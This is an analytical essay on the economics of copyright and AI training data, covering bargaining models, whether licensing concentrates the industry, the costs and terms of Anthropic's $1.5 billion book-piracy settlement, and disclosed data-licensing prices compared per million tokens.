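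The 2024 working paper reaches a different result for what it calls small models, where the source of the content is clear and the owner and AI provider can bargain. An example is a chatbot that answers questions about one television series. In this case, full copyright protection is better than none. The two sides agree on whatever use of the content maximises their joint profit, so copyright affects only what the provider pays, not how much it uses. The owner invests before the bargaining starts, and the prospect of a higher payment encourages it to produce better work, which also improves the AI product. With leakage of 0.2 and a *γ* of 0.5, for instance, the owner chooses a quality of 0.35 with copyright and 0.20 without it.

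Ross Intelligence, which wanted headnotes from one known owner, was closer to this small case. The model could explain why Thomson Reuters refused to license them. If the owner would lose more in sales than the developer would gain from the data, the two firms together do best when the developer doesn't use it. But that outcome may not suit lawyers who want a choice of search engines, and the model has only one developer, so it leaves out the value of having a second.

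### One buyer and many creators

*Market Design for AI* (Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, 2026) drops the assumption that negotiation is impossible and finds that strong property rights still fail. In its model, each of *N* creators produces an imperfect answer to a question. Creators can improve their accuracy at a cost that rises with its square. Their errors overlap because people in the same field tend to get the same things wrong. A single AI developer offers a price per unit of accuracy, buys the answers and combines them into a better one.

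Under free use, the price of content in the model is zero, so creators make no effort and there is no content to train on. This result is too extreme to take literally, because the model assumes creators can sell only to the AI developer, while novelists, for example, can also sell to readers.

Strong property rights do better, but creators still produce exactly half the accuracy that would be best for society. Farboodi and colleagues blame the overlap between creators together with the developer's market power. If the correlation between any two creators' errors is *ρ*, the developer pays

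*p = 1 / (2(1 + (N − 1)ρ))*

With 100 creators and no correlation, the price is 0.50. A correlation of just 0.1 cuts it to about 0.046. A developer that already has 99 similar articles gains little from one more, so each creator who sells makes everyone else's work less valuable.

The overlap explains why the price is low, but it doesn't explain the missing half, because the same algebra gives exactly one half when the correlation is zero. The shortfall arises because there is only one buyer. To get more accuracy, the developer has to raise the price it pays on everything it buys, so it stops buying too early. Competition between developers would be the natural remedy, but the model leaves it out. The concentration among AI firms that hurts the creators is therefore an assumption of the model.

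Under the same formula, if the number of creators rises from 100 to 1,000 and the correlation stays at 0.1, the developer's total bill for data falls by almost nine tenths. This implies that giving every writer a strong property right would make training data cheap. But the result assumes that writers accept whatever price the developer offers, and a publisher with a large archive doesn't have to.

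Farboodi and colleagues also find what they call an originality penalty. In a version of the model where creators differ in how closely they follow convention, the most original ones cut their effort to about half the ideal level, while conventional ones cut theirs by about a fifth at most. They conjecture that original creators will eventually leave, and that later AI models will get worse for lack of new material.

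The proposed remedy is an intermediary that bargains for creators collectively, as ASCAP does for songwriters in the United States. It would set a minimum price and pay a bonus for original work. Developers would pay a low fee for each unit of data and a high fixed fee for access.

That fixed fee is a problem for entry because it works like the $300 million in the opening example. A fee large enough to support many writers may be more than most start-ups can afford, and having fewer buyers would increase the market power that caused the original problem. The model doesn't capture this effect because it includes only one developer. An intermediary could avoid much of the problem by basing the access fee on revenue.

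*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the three one-developer models, has two creators who sell through a platform that also sells AI-generated content. If the platform doesn't pay for training data, it has to protect the weaker creator's sales to keep her from leaving with her data. If it does pay, she stays as a data supplier even after she has lost all her customers. Payment leaves both creators better off and consumers worse off. Because the model has only one platform, it can't show whether a second could open.

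*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) includes an incumbent and a newcomer, but it examines what developers charge for their models and how openly they share them, not rights in training data. Its main version also assumes that the newcomer enters. None of these four models predicts how many developers would remain under a given data rule.

### Does licensing concentrate the industry?

Christian Peukert, in an essay for *ProMarket*, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argues that licensing will leave fewer AI developers. He uses no equations, but his argument does involve competition between firms. In his account, licences are expensive to negotiate, so mainly large firms sign them and get data that their rivals can't. Better data improves their products, which attracts users, whose feedback improves the products further. Eventually the market tips, meaning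 the leader gets so far ahead that nobody can catch up.

In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, Abbott and Marar disagree with nearly every step and argue that data isn't currently a barrier. They write for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, do worry about concentration, but mostly because of the cost of computing power. Both papers discuss an industry with many competing developers, and neither models it formally.

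Peukert says that negotiating, auditing and integrating large content agreements takes specialised teams and a lot of capital. Abbott and Marar reply that new developers can raise capital, and list the funding of several young firms as of March 2024, including $5 billion for Anthropic, $553 million for Mistral, $435 million for Cohere and $321 million for AI21 Labs. These figures support Peukert's argument more than theirs, because a data fee of $300 million would have taken 6% of Anthropic's funding, more than half of Mistral's and 93% of AI21's.

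Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Abbott and Marar count an entry cost as a barrier only if it hinders entry in a way that leaves consumers worse off than government intervention would. By that test, a fee that shut out every newcomer might not be a barrier, because intervening could do more harm. The test is a sensible way to decide whether regulators should act, but it doesn't settle who can afford to build a model. In criticising regulation, Abbott and Marar also say that its fixed costs weigh most heavily on small firms, because large firms can spread them over more sales. A legal duty to license training data would have the same effect.

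Peukert also worries that one long exclusive contract could give a single developer sole access to an essential collection, such as decades of news reporting, and that volume discounts or early access could have a similar effect without formal exclusivity. Abbott and Marar think that owners will want to sell to both big and small developers, since selling data to one buyer doesn't use it up.

That is right for most data but can be wrong for data that developers can't do without. In the example from Schmalensee's model, one firm alone in a market earned $900 million, two firms earned $400 million each and three earned $225 million each. An owner of essential data could therefore charge a single buyer up to $900 million, two buyers up to $800 million in total, and three up to $675 million. The owner does best by selling to only one, because competition between buyers reduces their combined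 profit.

Few collections are that essential, however. The overlap between creators that Farboodi and colleagues describe hurts writers but helps newcomers. If a model learns much the same things from one newspaper's archive as from another's, an incumbent would have to buy exclusive rights to nearly all such archives to keep a rival out. Peukert's argument is therefore strongest for sources with no close substitute.

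Abbott and Marar also point to free datasets, including Common Crawl and The Pile, as a cheap way for newcomers to enter the market. But these datasets are free only as long as the law lets developers use them. The Pile contained the pirated books in Books3, and nobody paid the owners of most of the pages in Common Crawl. A strict rule on scraping would take away this source of cheap data for newcomers.

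The critics have the stronger argument about user feedback. People gain little from others using the same chatbot, whereas they do benefit when their friends join the same social network. Abbott and Marar add that the gains from more data shrink after a certain point. Korinek and Vipra agree that user feedback improves models, but say it isn't the main source of model quality. They also cite other work by Gans showing that firms that are behind can catch up if the returns to extra data shrink fast enough.

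Peukert has some evidence that a constant supply of data matters. In a large field experiment with colleagues, personalised news recommendations lost all their effect on clicks after a day and a half without fresh data on what the user had been reading. He acknowledges that news recommendation is an unusually fast-moving case. If data goes stale quickly, newcomers benefit because an incumbent's old archive gives it little protection, but they also have to keep paying for new material every year.

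Abbott and Marar's best evidence against tipping is the number of firms that have entered. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, and by November 2024 seventeen laboratories had models that beat the original version. xAI reached third place on one widely used ranking within 17 months of its founding, according to Korinek and Vipra. But a better model didn't always bring customers. Abbott and Marar report that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, both built on OpenAI's models, together still had 73.9% of the chatbot market in December 2025, down from 74.7% three months earlier.

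This history is a weak answer to Peukert because most of those firms entered while they could still take much of their text from the web without paying. It shows only that data didn't keep newcomers out when it was nearly free. xAI also isn't a typical newcomer, since it had a very rich founder and access to the posts on X.

Korinek and Vipra are also less reassured by fierce competition. Many digital platform markets had years of it, with heavy losses, before one or a few firms were left. They report that in 2024 the leading AI developers charged barely enough to cover the cost of running their models. That leaves little to cover fixed costs, so even a modest data fee could reduce the number of firms that survive.

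### Computing power as the larger cost

Korinek and Vipra treat data as one of three main inputs to a frontier model, along with skilled staff and computing power, which is the largest. They cite an estimate that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and a finding that such spending had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. As costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer developers, which pushes the industry towards a natural monopoly. The market is growing too, and they don't claim to know whether it will grow faster than costs.

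If spending had kept tripling at the same rate, a frontier training run would cost around $3.8 billion in 2026. A $300 million data fee would then have fallen from more than twice the computing bill to about 8% of it in three years. On that trend, the cost of data would explain less and less of why so few firms build frontier models, unless data prices rose just as fast.

Data costs and computing costs also affect each other. Developers can use one model to generate training text for another. Abbott and Marar expect this synthetic data to make entry easier, while Korinek and Vipra describe it as replacing data with computing power. That substitution helps a firm with plenty of chips but too few licences, whereas a start-up short of both would have to pay for computing instead of data.

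Korinek and Vipra also describe how a laboratory with a better internal model can use it to write code and do research, and so build the next model faster than its rivals. If this effect is strong, the leader could extend its lead even if every developer had the same data for free.

### Why a large firm might want to pay

A firm can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its rivals more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, an idea that Steven Salop and David Scheffman popularised in antitrust. Lemley and Noti-Victor (2025) apply it to AI in *Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Content Licensing*, suggesting that companies such as OpenAI and Amazon may be licensing content that fair use would have let them use for free, so that smaller rivals have to pay for it too.

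The size of the fee determines whether this makes sense for an incumbent. Suppose the Schmalensee example has only one possible rival. The incumbent would earn $900 million alone and $400 million with competition, so keeping the rival out is worth $500 million. The rival would also earn $400 million, so it stays out only if the fee is higher than that. The incumbent therefore gains from a fee that both firms must pay if the fee is between $400 million and $500 million. A lower fee leaves both firms poorer because the rival enters anyway, while a higher one costs the incumbent more than it gains by keeping the rival out.

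The cost of chips makes this narrow range much wider. If each firm must also spend $350 million on computing power, the rival has only $50 million left for data, so any fee between $50 million and $500 million keeps it out and leaves the incumbent better off. Expensive chips can therefore allow a data fee that is a minor part of the budget to determine whether the rival enters. If the chips cost more than $400 million, the rival stays out regardless of the fee.

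A 2% charge on revenue would cost the rival $8 million of its $400 million, so it could still afford the chips. An incumbent that wants to exclude newcomers should therefore prefer flat fees or prices per work, and one that argues for a revenue share probably has another motive. The statutory licence Peukert proposes, under which larger firms pay more, would be a poor way to raise rivals' costs.

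The motive is also weaker when there are already several large firms. With two incumbents, a third firm's arrival would cut each one's earnings from $400 million to $225 million, so each would pay at most $175 million to keep it out. But if the newcomer has no other costs, only a fee above $225 million would exclude it. A fee the incumbents are willing to pay can exclude the newcomer only if chips and other costs take more than $50 million of what it would earn. And if the licences are voluntary, each incumbent would rather let the other pay.

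Voluntary deals can raise a rival's costs only indirectly, by leading courts to count lost licence fees as harm or by encouraging publishers to demand payment from everyone else. Large developers also have ordinary reasons to sign them, such as avoiding lawsuits and getting fresh text in a convenient form.

These firms also don't behave as though they want everyone to pay. OpenAI is arguing in court in Manhattan that training is fair use, and a win would make it easier for its smaller rivals to train without a licence. A company whose main aim was to make data expensive for everyone would have a good reason to settle that case and pay. The lawsuit doesn't rule out the theory, though, because OpenAI also has a reason to avoid damages for past copying.

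## What the piracy settlements cost and who can absorb them

Statutory damages work much like a flat fee. The largest such bill so far is the $1.5 billion settlement Anthropic agreed to pay over its pirated library. Anthropic can easily afford that, but several smaller developers could not have. Whether this gives Anthropic a competitive advantage depends on how much the pirated books helped it.

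### What Anthropic agreed to

The settlement covers 482,460 books at $3,109 each before legal fees. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case from Alsup, approved it on 20 July 2026 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). By mid-April, owners had claimed 440,490 of the books, or 91.3%. Only 350 valid requests to opt out arrived on time, covering 1,802 books.

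That is an unusually high response for a class action, where by some estimates fewer than one in ten eligible people usually file a claim. The lawyers asked for $187.5 million in fees, and the judge awarded about $101.6 million. Claimants share what remains after fees and expenses, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* calculates that each claimed book should bring in about $3,127. An author whose publishing contract is still in force normally gives half of that to the publisher.

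The Final Column's *AI Copyright Litigation Tracker* (2025) lists Anthropic's four instalments as $300 million, $300 million, $450 million and $450 million, with the last due in September 2027. The first three make up 70% of the total, which matches the first payout of about 70% per book announced on the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

In return, the owners gave up their claims over how Anthropic obtained and copied the listed books before 25 August 2025, including copying for training. They kept any claims about Claude's output and about anything Anthropic did from that date on. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, but it doesn't have to destroy any model. One objector asked for models to be destroyed, and another wanted a ban on training with scanned books. Martínez-Olguín refused both requests because they went beyond the settlement.

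Three appeals followed. Two come from law firms that want a share of the fees, and neither would change what Anthropic pays. The third comes from a class member who objects to the size of the payouts, the fees and the exclusion of unregistered books. According to Writer Beware, she filed it in the wrong form on 31 August and was told to file again. PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026), citing a joint court filing, reports that the two sides still planned the first payments for the week of 23 November 2026.

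### Why most of the seven million copies cost nothing

Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, about fifteen for every book in the settlement. Duplicates explain some of the gap, since five copies of *The Herd* count as one work. The conditions for joining the class explain much of the rest. A book needed an ISBN or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent. Its owner also needed to have registered the copyright within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication.

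These conditions limited the class to books that qualify for statutory damages, and the lawyers could use the ISBN to match a downloaded file to a registration. But they also left out many authors, including some whose publishers had failed to register their books. Several Italian publishers were among those who asked Martínez-Olguín to widen the list. She declined, partly because anyone whose book isn't on it can still sue.

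Few of these owners are likely to sue. Without statutory damages, the most obvious loss an owner could claim is one sale. Books average about $20, according to the law professor Deven Desai, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*. No lawyer would take a case that small on its own.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement comes to about $214 for each of the seven million copies it pirated, much less than the headline figure suggests. The earlier estimate of $3 billion for a million pirated books assumed that every book would qualify. At Anthropic's actual ratio, a million files would cost about $214 million. Buying a used copy for $10 is therefore cheaper than pirating it if the chance of having to pay is above roughly 1 in 21, rather than the 1 in 300 implied by the earlier estimate. A developer that pirated only recent American bestsellers would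 owe far more per file, because their publishers are much more likely to have registered them.

### What a trial could have cost

Alsup had set the trial for 1 December 2025. If the authors had won, a jury could have chosen any figure in the statutory range for each of the 482,460 books.

| Award per book | Total |
|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $362 million |
| $3,109 (the settlement) | $1.5 billion |
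| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum for wilful infringement) | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic had warned of damages above $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* (2025). Seven million copies at $150,000 each come to $1.05 trillion, but reaching a total that size would require nearly every file to be a different book with a timely registration. For the books that did qualify, the maximum was about a fourteenth of that. This was still an alarming sum for a company that investors valued at $183 billion a few months later.

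A verdict near the top of the statutory range might not have survived. Martínez-Olguín quoted an earlier ruling's warning that courts see a possible due process problem when a very large class seeks statutory damages. At the low end, Alsup described $750 as the most common award in copyright cases. If Anthropic had been certain to lose and to pay exactly that amount, settling for four times as much would have been a very bad deal.

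The deal looks sensible as insurance, though. Suppose the jury would award either $750 or $30,000 a book. An 8% chance of the higher award would bring the expected bill to $1.5 billion. If the higher award were $150,000, a chance of about 1.6% would be enough. A company that had knowingly downloaded millions of books from pirate sites could hardly rule out an award that high.

The authors were taking a risk too. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025) reports that Anthropic had asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn the order that let them sue as a class, arguing that it put "inordinate pressure" on the company to settle whatever the merits. If Anthropic had won that appeal, each owner would have had to sue separately, and very few people would hire a lawyer to recover $750. The same seven million downloads could have cost $1.5 billion or almost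 nothing, depending on a procedural ruling that has little to do with AI.

This is why the $3,000 is a poor guide to the price of training data. Anthropic paid it to avoid one trial, got no books for the money, and must destroy the pirated copies it had. The settlement also sets up no licensing scheme for the future, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *What You Need to Know About the Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement* points out. To train on one of those books now, Anthropic has to buy a copy like anyone else. A developer whose case had gone to Judge Chhabria, who treated downloading as part of a fair use, would presumably have paid much less over the same list of books.

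### Which developers could pay

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic was valued at $183 billion in December 2025 and $965 billion by June 2026. The $1.5 billion settlement therefore fell from 0.8% of the company's value to less than 0.2% in about six months.

Anthropic's accounts also suggest that it can absorb the settlement. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026), so the settlement equals about 17 days of sales. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes to revaluing notes as Anthropic's stock rose. The company still had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year and $131 billion on hand.

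The table below compares the same bill with that cash and with the funding totals that Abbott and Marar listed for March 2024. The smaller firms may have raised more since then, but the totals show what developers of that size had raised while Anthropic still held its pirated library.

| Developer | Money | $1.5 billion settlement | $362 million minimum at trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2026 | $131 billion on hand | 1% | 0.3% |
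| Anthropic, March 2024 | $5 billion raised | 30% | 7% |
| Mistral, March 2024 | $553 million raised | 271% | 65% |
| Cohere, March 2024 | $435 million raised | 345% | 83% |
| AI21 Labs, March 2024 | $321 million raised | 467% | 113% |

Even the lowest ordinary award on every book would have exceeded all the money AI21 had ever raised. Paying $1.5 billion would also have severely strained Anthropic's finances in early 2024, about eighteen months before it settled.

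Past funding isn't quite the right test, because a promising firm can raise more. New investors would be putting in money that goes straight to the authors, so they would want a share of the firm in exchange:

*share given up = settlement / value of the firm without the debt*

At its $183 billion valuation, Anthropic could have covered the $1.5 billion settlement by selling 0.8% of its equity. A firm worth $10 billion would have to sell 15%, and one worth $3 billion would have to sell half. A firm worth less than $1.5 billion could not raise enough even by selling all its equity, so it would fail unless the authors accepted less. In practice the threshold is probably well above $1.5 billion, because founders and early investors have little reason to continue if they would keep only a small stake. Paying in instalments helps a little. A firm worth $1 billion that expects to be worth $10 billion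 in two years might survive on Anthropic's payment schedule, because it would need only $300 million at the start.

A start-up worth $50 million can't lose more than $50 million, however many books it has pirated, so the cost formula given earlier overstates what piracy costs very small firms. Authors also have less reason to sue them. Mid-sized firms are in the worst position because they have enough money to attract a lawsuit but too little to settle it. Plaintiffs can also pursue founders personally, as the music publishers did with Dario Amodei in one of their suits, though so far without success.

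The digital rights group EFF argues that the AI copyright cases will decide whether only wealthy companies can take part in AI development. That seems too strong for piracy claims alone. The liability would ruin most start-ups, but a start-up can avoid it by not downloading pirated books. It has a real complaint only if its older rivals gained something from piracy that it can no longer get.

### Growing first and paying later

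Early developers arguably gained an advantage by using pirated books years before they had to pay for them. Anthropic first downloaded pirated books in 2021, when it was a new company with little money. By the time it agreed to a settlement in 2025, it had raised billions and built successful products, and its last instalment is not due until 2027. A newcomer that pirates books today will face plaintiffs who know what to look for, and a jury is more likely to think it knew that what it was doing was wrong.

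Settling later can also take a smaller share of a company than buying the books at the start. At Desai's $20 a book, seven million books would have cost $140 million, or 28% of the value of a start-up worth $500 million. If the start-up instead pirates the books and settles for $1.5 billion once it is worth $183 billion, the settlement costs 0.8% of its value. Piracy costs more than ten times as much in dollars, but the owners keep far more of the business. Desai said Anthropic "should've just bought them", which is plainly true in dollars but less obvious for a founder who expects the company's value to multiply by several hundred.

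But this works only if the pirated books helped the company grow. In the settlement, Anthropic states that no part of the two pirated collections at issue, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, was in the training data of any commercially released model. Martínez-Olguín repeated the statement in her order without testing it. The statement is still some evidence, because a false statement in a court-approved agreement could be very expensive.

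The statement covers only two collections and leaves out models that Anthropic built but never released. Researchers could have learned from such models that books were worth having, and deleting the files does not erase that knowledge. The knowledge probably shaped Anthropic's decision in 2024 to spend many millions of dollars on print books. The advantage is modest, because a newcomer can learn the same thing from the court's opinion.

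The other large defendants don't fit the argument neatly. Meta used shadow libraries for its Llama models, but it was already one of the world's richest companies, so it didn't need piracy to get started. Chhabria has also accepted its fair use defence for training, so it may never have to pay for training on the books. OpenAI was once small and has grown enormously, so it would be the best example if the plaintiffs in Manhattan prove that it trained its products on pirated books, but no judge has yet ruled on that.

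Any advantage may also fade. Anthropic can't use the destroyed files in future models, and it now has a scanned library to use instead. Developers replace their models often, so a model released in 2026 may depend very little on text that its maker downloaded in 2021. It could still depend on that text indirectly if an older model helped generate or select its training data.

A start-up that builds on Meta's Llama benefits from whatever the model learned from pirated books without downloading any itself. This doesn't help a firm that wants to train a frontier model from scratch, and courts haven't settled whether building on such a model carries any liability.

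Newcomers have some legal guidance that the first developers lacked. Randy McCarthy, a lawyer quoted in IPWatchdog's *Anthropic Settlement with Authors Could Set an AI Industry Precedent* (2025), reads the law as allowing training on any copy that a developer obtained lawfully. His reading is too confident, since it rests on one trial court's ruling. Still, a firm starting today can read Alsup's order and buy second-hand books from the start, whereas Anthropic spent years unsure which route was safe and paid $1.5 billion after choosing the wrong one.

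On balance, the pay-later argument is right about financing, but its claim about competition is mostly unproven. An early developer could put off paying for books until the payment hardly mattered, and a newcomer can't safely do that. Still, the newcomer's extra burden is the price of the books, not $1.5 billion, and the public record doesn't yet contain a clear case of a small company that grew large by selling models trained on pirated text.

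### Other piracy claims

The settlement removed nearly all of Anthropic's exposure on the listed books. The 1,802 books whose owners opted out on time could cost Anthropic at most about $270 million. A hundred of the authors and publishers who opted out have since sued, according to Writer Beware. John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, and five other authors have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Perplexity. Faisal (2026) reports in *Pulitzer Winner John Carreyrou Sues Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and Perplexity* that they consider the settlement far too small.

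The music publishers' second suit against Anthropic, which a judge has dismissed for now, covers more than 20,000 songs that the publishers say Anthropic took from pirate sites. They expected it to be one of the largest copyright cases ever filed in the United States outside a class action, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. At the rate Anthropic paid for books, 20,000 songs would cost about $62 million, while the statutory maximum is $3 billion, so the statutory range is a poor guide to what a case is worth.

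*Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a map by the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, is the fullest list of cases. It shows 138 US suits on 29 August 2026, up from the 57 the blog counted in late October 2025, about a month after Alsup preliminarily approved the settlement. The settlement may have encouraged some of the new suits. In February the blog described a new case against Adobe as another example of the "Shadow Library Strategy", meaning a suit built around where the books came from.

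The total overstates how many developers face piracy claims. It includes cases that have settled or ended, suits against pirate sites such as Anna's Archive, suits that name executives, and disputes over images, voices and search results. Several companies also appear many times. Even so, most of the large American developers are among those counted.

The book cases on the map include suits against OpenAI, Microsoft, Apple, NVIDIA, Salesforce and Databricks, none of them marked as settled. The cases against OpenAI and Microsoft are before the same judge in Manhattan. Apple faces three suits. Cleary Gottlieb expected motions in 2026 that could decide the main book case against NVIDIA. In *Kadrey*, Meta still faces the torrenting claim, and the law professor Contreras (2026) listed a trial on the remaining issues as scheduled.

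The amount these defendants could owe depends mostly on whether the authors can sue as a class. *Kadrey* has thirteen plaintiffs. If each owned ten registered books, Meta would owe at most $19.5 million, which it could easily pay. A class the size of the one in *Bartz* would raise the maximum to $72 billion. Meta, Apple, Microsoft and NVIDIA could all pay a settlement like Anthropic's without changing their plans, so we will learn little from these cases about who can afford to compete.

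The smaller defendants would be better evidence of who can absorb a settlement. They include the chip maker Cerebras, the cloud company Together, the video start-up Runway and the music generators Suno and Udio. By August, Suno had settled with one of the three record companies suing it, and Udio with two of its three. But the map doesn't list the amounts, and a music generator needs far less money than a frontier language model. The map shows no small developer of language models that has settled over pirated books.

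## What disclosed licensing deals show about the price of data

Licences are a better guide to what data costs than the Anthropic settlement, because either side could have refused the deal. But most buyers and sellers keep the price secret. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 deals compiled from public disclosures and company filings, with amounts for only 16.

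Reddit's data sales are the easiest to check because it reports its revenue to investors. In the filing for its 2024 share sale, it disclosed contracts worth at least $203 million over the following two to three years, according to 404 Media. Jia and colleagues misread this as money Reddit had already made. The prices of its two biggest deals come only from the press. Sherwood News' *Reddit bounces on report that it’s in talks with Google, OpenAI* puts the Google and OpenAI deals at $60 million a year each.

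Those reports fit Reddit's accounts. Two deals worth $60 million a year each would bring in $30 million a quarter, and Reddit's "other" revenue, which includes licensing, was $35 million in the second quarter of 2025. Reddit (2025) reported $36 million for the next quarter. In the second quarter of 2026 the figure was $43 million, about 5% of the company's revenue, according to The Motley Fool's *Reddit's Data Licensing Revenue Grew 24% to $43 Million*.

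The table lists the main deals. The HarperCollins price comes from Barcott (2025) in *Tech Policy Press*, and the amounts for all sellers except Reddit and HarperCollins come from Jia and colleagues.

| Seller | Buyer | Year | Amount | Length | What the licence covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | All buyers signed before the share sale | 2024 | At least $203 million | 2–3 years | Users' posts and comments |
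| Reddit | Google | 2024 | $60 million a year (press reports) | Not disclosed | Users' posts and comments |
| Reddit | OpenAI | 2024 | $60 million a year (press reports) | Not disclosed | Users' posts and comments |
| Reddit | All buyers | 2026 | At most $43 million | Second quarter only | Users' posts and comments |
| News Corp | OpenAI | 2024 | About $250 million | 5 years | Paywalled news, and summaries in ChatGPT |
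| The New York Times | Amazon | 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | News |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | 2024 | $5,000 a title | 3 years | Training on some non-fiction books |
| Wiley | Unnamed large technology company | 2024 | $44 million | Not disclosed | Academic works |
| Taylor & Francis | Microsoft | 2024 | $10 million | Not disclosed | Academic works |
| Taylor & Francis | Unnamed | 2024 | $65 million | Not disclosed | Academic works |
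| Shutterstock | Amazon, Apple, Google, OpenAI | 2024 | $25–50 million each | Not disclosed | Images |
| Freepik | Unnamed | 2024 | $6 million | Not disclosed | Images |
| Yelp | Perplexity | 2024 | $25 million | Not disclosed | Users' reviews |
| AudioSparx | Stability AI | 2023 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Music, to train a music generator |
| Symphonic Distribution | Musical AI | 2024 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Music |

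None of the 2025 deals that Jia and colleagues found has a public price, so apart from Reddit's revenue these figures are about two years old. There is little sign of a boom in Reddit's accounts since then. Its "other" revenue grew 24% in the year to mid-2026, while its advertising revenue grew 64%, according to EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook*. The 24% growth could also come from new customers rather than higher prices.

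### What the money buys

A licence can cover permission to train, reliable access to the text, the right to show users excerpts or summaries, or retrieval of new articles as they appear. Many deals bundle several of these, so most of the headline price of a "training data deal" may be for things other than training.

Reddit mostly sells access to its users' posts. The law professor Matthew Sag, writing in the same *ProMarket* symposium as Peukert, points out that Reddit doesn't own the copyright in those posts. Users give Reddit a non-exclusive licence, which includes the right to pass the posts on for AI training. A company with only a non-exclusive licence can't sue for copyright infringement, so Google isn't paying to avoid a copyright suit from Reddit.

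Google pays Reddit for a dependable official data feed, whereas a scraper can break whenever a site changes its layout. Payment also removes the risk that Reddit will sue for breach of its terms of use. Because Reddit can pass on its users' permission, the deal probably also gives Google some protection against copyright claims from those users.

Sag describes OpenAI's news deals with News Corp and the German publisher Axel Springer as a fee for access to paywalled articles plus a licence to give ChatGPT users summaries of them. According to Barcott, the *Financial Times* also required ChatGPT to credit it for summaries of its articles. Sag thinks a developer has good reason to license such summaries even if training is fair use, because a chatbot that has just retrieved an article tends to quote or closely paraphrase it.

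Smith (2025), general counsel of the News/Media Alliance, a trade group for publishers, writes in *Licensing of Text for Generative AI* that some developers may be hedging their legal position by claiming to license only "access" to works. Stratton (2025), a former lawyer for the Association of American Publishers, suggests in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers’ Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees* that developers prefer not to call their deals training licences because signing such licences could weaken their fair use defence.

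That is plausible for the news deals, whose contracts are mostly secret, but not for Reddit. Reddit has no copyright claim of its own to sell, whatever the parties call the contract.

The HarperCollins deal gives the clearest price for permission to train. Microsoft could have bought any of the books in a shop, so nearly all of the $5,000 per book must have been for the right to train on it. But the deal became public in November 2024, seven months before Alsup's ruling on scanned books. A developer that trusts that ruling can now get the same text for perhaps $10 and keep it beyond the license's three-year term. Such a developer would probably not pay $5,000 for a license.

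### The price of a million tokens

A common unit makes the deals easier to compare. Spread over five years, News Corp's $250 million comes to $50 million a year, slightly less than Reddit reportedly gets from Google. The HarperCollins price is $1,667 per title per year. To compare a newspaper with a book or a comment, though, we need a price for a given amount of text:

*price per million tokens per year = annual payment / millions of tokens covered*

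A book of 100,000 tokens is a tenth of a million, so HarperCollins's $1,667 a year works out to about $16,700 per million tokens.

Reddit had more than one billion posts and 16 billion comments by the end of 2023. If they average 50 tokens each, which is a guess, they total about 850 billion tokens, and Google's $60 million a year comes to about $71 per million tokens. But Google could already have scraped much of the old material, so it may be paying for new material. By Reddit's count, users added an average of 1.2 million posts and 7.5 million comments a day in 2023, or about 159 billion tokens a year on the same guess. Counting only that new material, the price is about $378 per million tokens.

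News Corp doesn't say how much text its deal covers. Sag and another law professor, Peter Yu, estimate that *The New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3. That implies roughly 47 million tokens a year, or 475 books. If News Corp's many papers together write ten times as much, OpenAI is paying about $105,000 per million tokens of new articles. If the deal also covers twenty years of back issues, and OpenAI values those equally, the price drops to about $5,300.

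| Deal | Text covered | Price per million tokens per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit and Google, whole archive | 850 billion tokens | $71 |
| Reddit and Google, new posts only | 159 billion tokens | $378 |
| News Corp and OpenAI, twenty-year archive | 9.5 billion tokens | $5,300 |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | 100,000 tokens a title | $16,700 |
| News Corp and OpenAI, new articles only | 475 million tokens | $105,000 |

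For comparison, a $10 second-hand book costs $100 per million tokens, paid once. The individual figures depend heavily on guesses, and a different guess about what News Corp sold changes the estimated price of its data twentyfold. But no sensible guess about the length of a Reddit comment would close the gap between Reddit's price and HarperCollins's.

Part of the gap comes from who has to agree to the sale. Microsoft needed each author's permission, and the author gets half of the $5,000. An author who would license a book for $2,500 might ignore an offer of $25. Reddit doesn't have to ask its users or pay them. If it split Google's $60 million a year equally across the archive, users would get about a third of a cent per post or comment each year.

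Quality also affects the price, since an edited book is better training text than most comment threads. But quality can hardly explain the whole difference, because the same book sells second-hand for $10.

News is also expensive because it is hard to replace. A developer can swap one old novel for another, but answering questions about this morning's events requires new reporting, which only a limited number of organisations produce. News publishers also own much of what they print, so they can sue. *The New York Times* is suing OpenAI and News Corp is not, so some of the $250 million may be the price of avoiding a lawsuit.

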